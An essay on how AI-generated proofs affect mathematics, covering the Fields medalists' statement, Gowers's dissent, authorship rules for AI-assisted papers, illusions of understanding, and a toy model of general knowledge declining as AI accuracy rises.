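Mathematics is the best test of these two views. In most sciences, a result nobody understands is hard to trust, so researchers have a practical reason to seek understanding, but in mathematics a computer can confirm every step of a proof even when nobody understands why the theorem is true.

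### Results or understanding

András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, makes the best case for putting results first in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He imagines cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but refuse because they value the slow work of running experiments. He thinks mathematicians who want to keep some problems for people are in the same position. If those problems matter to the public, keeping AI away from them holds back something useful, and if they don't, the public may wonder why it pays for them. Juhász believes they matter, and points out that partial differential equations and other parts of mathematics have helped research on detecting and treating cancer.

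Many mathematicians also care most about getting the answer. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that truth and beauty are there from a distance, "but when you're zoomed in, you just want to win".

A theorem can be useful before anybody understands its proof. Number theorists have published many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Its proof in November made all of them unconditional, so readers can now rely on them without knowing anything about the argument.

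The classic statement of the other view predates language models and comes from William Thurston, another Fields medalist. He thought the right question to ask about mathematicians was how they "advance human understanding of mathematics", as Sanderson (2026) recalls in *If math is more than proof*. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further and calls proofs the residue of mathematical work and shared understanding its real product. On this view, a theorem that comes without understanding is like the software in the antibiotic laboratory that correctly picks out resistant strains. The laboratory can use it on the next strain, but nobody there can say what would happen with a different drug.

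The cancer analogy is weaker than it looks. A patient can benefit from a cure without understanding the biology, but few people outside mathematics need to know that a particular theorem is true. They mostly use the methods that mathematicians developed along the way, and somebody has to understand a method to apply it. If AI also gets good at applying the methods, this practical argument for human understanding weakens, and its defenders have to argue that understanding is worth having for its own sake.

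A mathematician writing in Boston Review suggests that colleagues talk about "understanding" partly because it sounds more respectable than playing. Some would happily say they are playing, but it is harder to ask taxpayers to fund that. In one year, the word "understanding" appeared in the abstracts of nine in ten of the department's grant proposals to the National Science Foundation.

### The Fields medalists' statement

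OpenAI's September announcement was about the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao signed and posted on his blog. They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but they think companies harm mathematics by using those problems as benchmarks.

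The medalists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for understanding more. For generations nobody could do it without new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until they fitted into a textbook. The proxy fails if a company can produce a solution without anybody understanding the ideas. They fear that turning out "true/false" statements ever faster "could destroy fertile ground", and that an idea from an AI will never fully develop unless willing mathematicians take it up. They also complain that rushed announcements leave no time to write up a proof properly or to credit earlier work.

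Tao has also argued that people who spend years trying to prove something become experts and learn about the surrounding mathematics, such as which methods get stuck and where. People who receive only the finished proof don't gain that expertise or knowledge.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about eleven, beginning with the claim that the difference between two cubes is never a cube. He wrote down the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 and took their differences, then the differences of those differences.

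| Step | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences of those | 12, 18, 24 |
| And again | 6, 6 |

He found that starting from *n*th powers always leads to a row of identical numbers, each equal to *n*!, which is 6 for cubes. This did not help him with Fermat. But when a teacher covered difference sequences years later, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

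Gowers nevertheless declined to sign. He thinks mathematicians lie on a spectrum from those who value understanding as a way to solve problems to those who value problems as a way to understand. He worried that the letter implied that a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, had the wrong temperament. He also suspects that most signatories care less about what each person learns than about what mathematicians understand collectively.

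The by-products that research loses to new technology aren't always worth saving. Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, remembers going to the library for one book and finding a better one beside it on the shelf. Online search ended that, and Gans hasn't been in a library for decades. The comparison is a little too favorable to AI, since people can still browse other books online, but there is no obvious substitute for the experience of failing at a problem for two years. If developers published their models' failed attempts in readable form, researchers could learn some of what doesn't work, but they wouldn't gain the expertise that comes from failing themselves.

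### Can people study machine proofs instead?

The main reply to the medalists is that mathematicians can learn from a machine's proof just as they learn from each other's. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes this argument in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). An AI's work may take many mathematicians to interpret, but so may some human work. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested, and Nguyen concludes that building on verified machine proofs adds to their toolkit. Juhász similarly expects that a readable machine proof will give people new techniques to study and generalize.

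This reply is right about what is possible, but whether it will happen depends on whether anybody is rewarded for doing it. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, agrees with the medalists that understanding matters, but finds it strange for a profession to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it. Many of the young mathematicians in the MIT survey didn't want that job.

Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, has the most concrete proposal. He wants universities to give credit for a "motivated explanation" much as they have for a new proof. Unlike a proof, which starts with definitions, a motivated explanation introduces a new concept only once the reader has seen the problem it solves. It may begin with a simple idea that turns out to be wrong and then repair it. A reader can judge the explanation by asking, at each new idea, whether it is clear how somebody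 would have thought of it.

Sanderson admits there will never be a version of Lean for this, so committees would have to rely on judgement, which has its own problems. The profession has far to go, as his own example shows. Gowers spent about half his working time for some five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a large guide to the subject, and has said he felt free to do so because he already had a Fields Medal.

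### How long does it take to absorb an AI proof?

In the best-dated case of experts building on an AI result, the follow-up took days or weeks. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a result on a question of Erdős's about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly the same distance apart. Shortly afterwards Will Sawin, a Princeton mathematician, improved the result and worked out an explicit exponent for how fast the number of pairs can grow, which Computational Complexity (2026) had reported by 27 May. Improving a bound requires understanding why the argument works, so this is decent evidence that at least one unusually good mathematician understood it. It doesn't show that the ideas have reached anyone else.

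Checking can also be quick, as it was for the gluon formula and the attack on HAWK. But checking a formula, or an attack on one's own design, takes less work than learning a new theory.

Larger proofs have taken longer to confirm. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture that the work needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. A month later no human had confirmed either argument, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Other instances of Anthropic's models had reviewed the company's Lean proof and compared it with the printed version. Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes the formal statement in the code, but a reader still has to understand enough to see that this statement matches the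 theorem in the paper.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with Claude, announced it on 20 November in a four-page note, together with 17 million lines of Lean. At a thousand lines a day, reading them would take more than 46 years. Nobody needs to, since the computer has checked them. But Juhász's argument assumed a proof that people can read, and mathematicians will first have to extract one from the Lean code.

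Proofs by humans can also take experts years to understand. Experts took about three years to work through Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which he posted in 2002 and 2003, but in those years they had only one such proof to deal with. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in late November OpenAI and Anthropic proved another famous conjecture, about the limits of efficient calculation, within hours of each other. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the mathematicians who advise OpenAI called its October release of 722 papers "the beginning, not the completion".

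The profession has enough people to digest that release. If each paper took one mathematician a month, which is a guess, 722 people could finish in a month, and more than 7,200 had signed the medalists' statement within five days. The profession is more likely to be short of people who know the right subject and have a reason to drop their own work, and that shortage would get worse if releases kept coming at this rate.

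### Who signs the paper?

Mathematicians might have more reason to digest AI proofs if they could get credit for it. Readers could also once use a byline to see whom to ask. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group published in June and the International Mathematical Union endorsed, reserves credit and responsibility for humans. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) reaches the same conclusion, arguing that nobody can hold an AI agent morally responsible.

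OpenAI signs papers whose proofs were made entirely by AI as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). When OpenAI released ten results in August, it argued that putting human names on such a proof would misrepresent how the proof came about. In the statement, quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the proofs being correct but attributes the arguments to its system. The Association for Computing Machinery, a leading publisher in computer science, would accept neither practice, because it requires every author to be an identifiable human being and doesn't allow collective authorship.

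Scientists outside the companies have improvised ways to credit AI. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett report in *What does generative AI mean for science?* that in February four physicists included Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. According to Scientific American, two groups of cryptographers who got the core ideas for their proofs from GPT-5.6 listed only humans as authors and credited the model in the text. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney signed the Leiden Declaration but commented that its rule about human authors was already unrealistic.

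Disclosure of AI use has spread faster than agreement about bylines. In Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rises from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credit AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Quanta put the share that disclosed AI contributions at about half by late November.

Readers lose something whichever rule is adopted. An author who knows only that Lean accepted a proof can take responsibility for its correctness but can't explain to a student why it works.

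### Thinking that you understand

An author may also believe they understand a result and be wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024), anthropologist Lisa Messeri and cognitive scientist M. J. Crockett examined how scientists hope to use AI, from digesting the literature to standing in for human subjects. They argued that trusting AI as a partner makes people prone to particular mistakes about their own knowledge.

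AI can create an *illusion of explanatory depth*. The antibiotic laboratory's software predicts resistance correctly, so the researchers feel they know what causes resistance, when they only know how to get a prediction. AI can also create an *illusion of exploratory breadth*, in which scientists think they are considering every plausible hypothesis but consider only those that suit the tool. AI papers crowd around topics with plenty of data, as one would expect if this were happening. Scientists may also treat AI as objective and overlook the viewpoints that come from its training data and developers.

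The mechanism is plausible because people are bad at separating what they know from what others know. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016) told people about newly discovered natural phenomena without explaining them. People rated their own understanding higher when they heard that scientists could explain a phenomenon, but not when the scientists were keeping the explanation secret. Access to an explanation therefore seems to be what matters, and a language model gives its users that access for almost anything.

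Later tests have given mixed results on how well people judge their own performance or learning with AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use AI to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school entrance test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about four points. People who knew more about AI judged themselves less accurately. By contrast, the students in Contractor and Reyes's study and the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's seemed to have some idea of how AI had affected their learning.

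These studies measured how well people judged a score or their own learning on a short task, which isn't quite what Messeri and Crockett meant by the illusion of explanatory depth. A direct test would ask scientists who had analysed their data with AI how well they understood the result, then have them predict the outcome of a new experiment. Until someone runs that test, the illusion is a well-motivated worry about scientists rather than an established effect.

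### Can shared knowledge run down?

The worry grows if many people learn less at once, because they also learn from each other. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built an economic model of this in which people need two kinds of knowledge to make a good decision. *General knowledge*, such as how antibiotics work, belongs to everybody. *Context-specific knowledge*, such as what is wrong with a particular patient, concerns one person's problem. Each kind is worth more when a person has more of the other.

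When people work to solve their own problems, they also add a little to general knowledge. For example, a doctor who works out why a treatment failed may tell colleagues. People get hardly any of this wider benefit themselves, so even without AI they put in less effort than would be best for everyone. An AI agent that gives good advice about a particular patient improves the immediate decision, but it also gives the doctor less reason to work out the problem and so add to general knowledge. According to *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), general knowledge can then settle at a low level if human effort is sufficiently *elastic* (responsive to rewards), and more accurate AI can leave people worse off.

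A simpler version of the model, with invented numbers, shows why elasticity matters so much. It has four variables:

- *K* is the stock of general knowledge, which starts at 1.
- *a* is the share of people's own problems that the AI solves correctly.
- *e* is the effort people make to solve those problems themselves, from 0 to 1.
- *ε* is the elasticity of effort. If *ε* is 2, a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by about 2%.

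Suppose that someone who makes a full effort (*e* = 1) solves half of their problems without AI. If *K* is the stock of general knowledge and *a* is the chance that the AI finds the answer, the chance of a good decision is *K* × [1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*/2)], where the brackets contain the chance that the AI or the person finds the answer. Effort helps only when the AI is wrong, and helps more when there is more general knowledge to combine it with, so its benefit is proportional to *K*(1 − *a*). Suppose also that *e* = (4*K*(1 − *a*))<sup>*ε*</sup>, up to a maximum of 1, where *ε* is how strongly effort responds to that benefit. A tenth of general knowledge goes out of date every year and people's effort replaces it, so next year's stock is 0.9*K* + 0.1*e*.

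| Accuracy of the AI | Good decisions in the first year (*ε* = 2) | Good decisions in the long run (*ε* = 2) | Good decisions in the long run (*ε* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 80% | 86% | 0% | 70% |
| 90% | 91% | 0% | 37% |

When the AI is up to 75% accurate, the reward is high enough for people to make a full effort, and AI only helps. Above 75%, people put in less effort and the stock of knowledge shrinks. Each 1% fall in the stock then reduces the reward for effort by another 1%. If effort falls by more than 1% in response (*ε* > 1), new knowledge never keeps pace with the loss of old knowledge, and the stock falls to zero. If effort falls by less than 1% (*ε* < 1), the decline stops, at 80% of the original stock when the AI is 80% accurate and at 40% when it is 90% accurate.

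So collapse requires both accurate AI and elastic effort. It is also easy to miss while it is happening. With an AI that is 80% accurate and an *ε* of 2, the share of good decisions rises from 50% to 86% in the first year, but ten years later it is back to 51%.

Nobody has measured the elasticity that the result depends on, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* lists this among the model's main weaknesses. The best evidence it cites for the mechanism is a 25% fall in public contributions to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. This shows that people share less when they can ask a chatbot. But if most of the missing questions had already been answered, little knowledge was lost.

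The assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge is just as important, and harder to defend after a year in which AI proved many theorems. In the example with 80% accuracy, if AI added to general knowledge at half the rate people do at full effort, the stock would grow instead of collapsing.

The model also fits researchers less well than doctors or programmers. Researchers' job is to produce general knowledge, and journals and universities reward them for sharing it, so good advice may change their effort less. But the reward is mostly for getting a result first, and AI now makes that hard.

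The economists who built the model recommend limiting AI's accuracy to below what is possible, which is politically infeasible according to the critique. Better pooling of what people learn looks more practical, and the critique also favours it. If sharing had made the stock of knowledge one and a half times as large before AI arrived, the threshold in the example would rise from 75% to about 83%.

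For mathematics, much depends on what counts as part of the stock. If Nguyen is right that people can build on theorems they haven't digested, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis entered the stock when Lean verified it. But if the medalists are right, most of the proof's value will come only when someone turns its 17 million lines into an argument a graduate student can follow.
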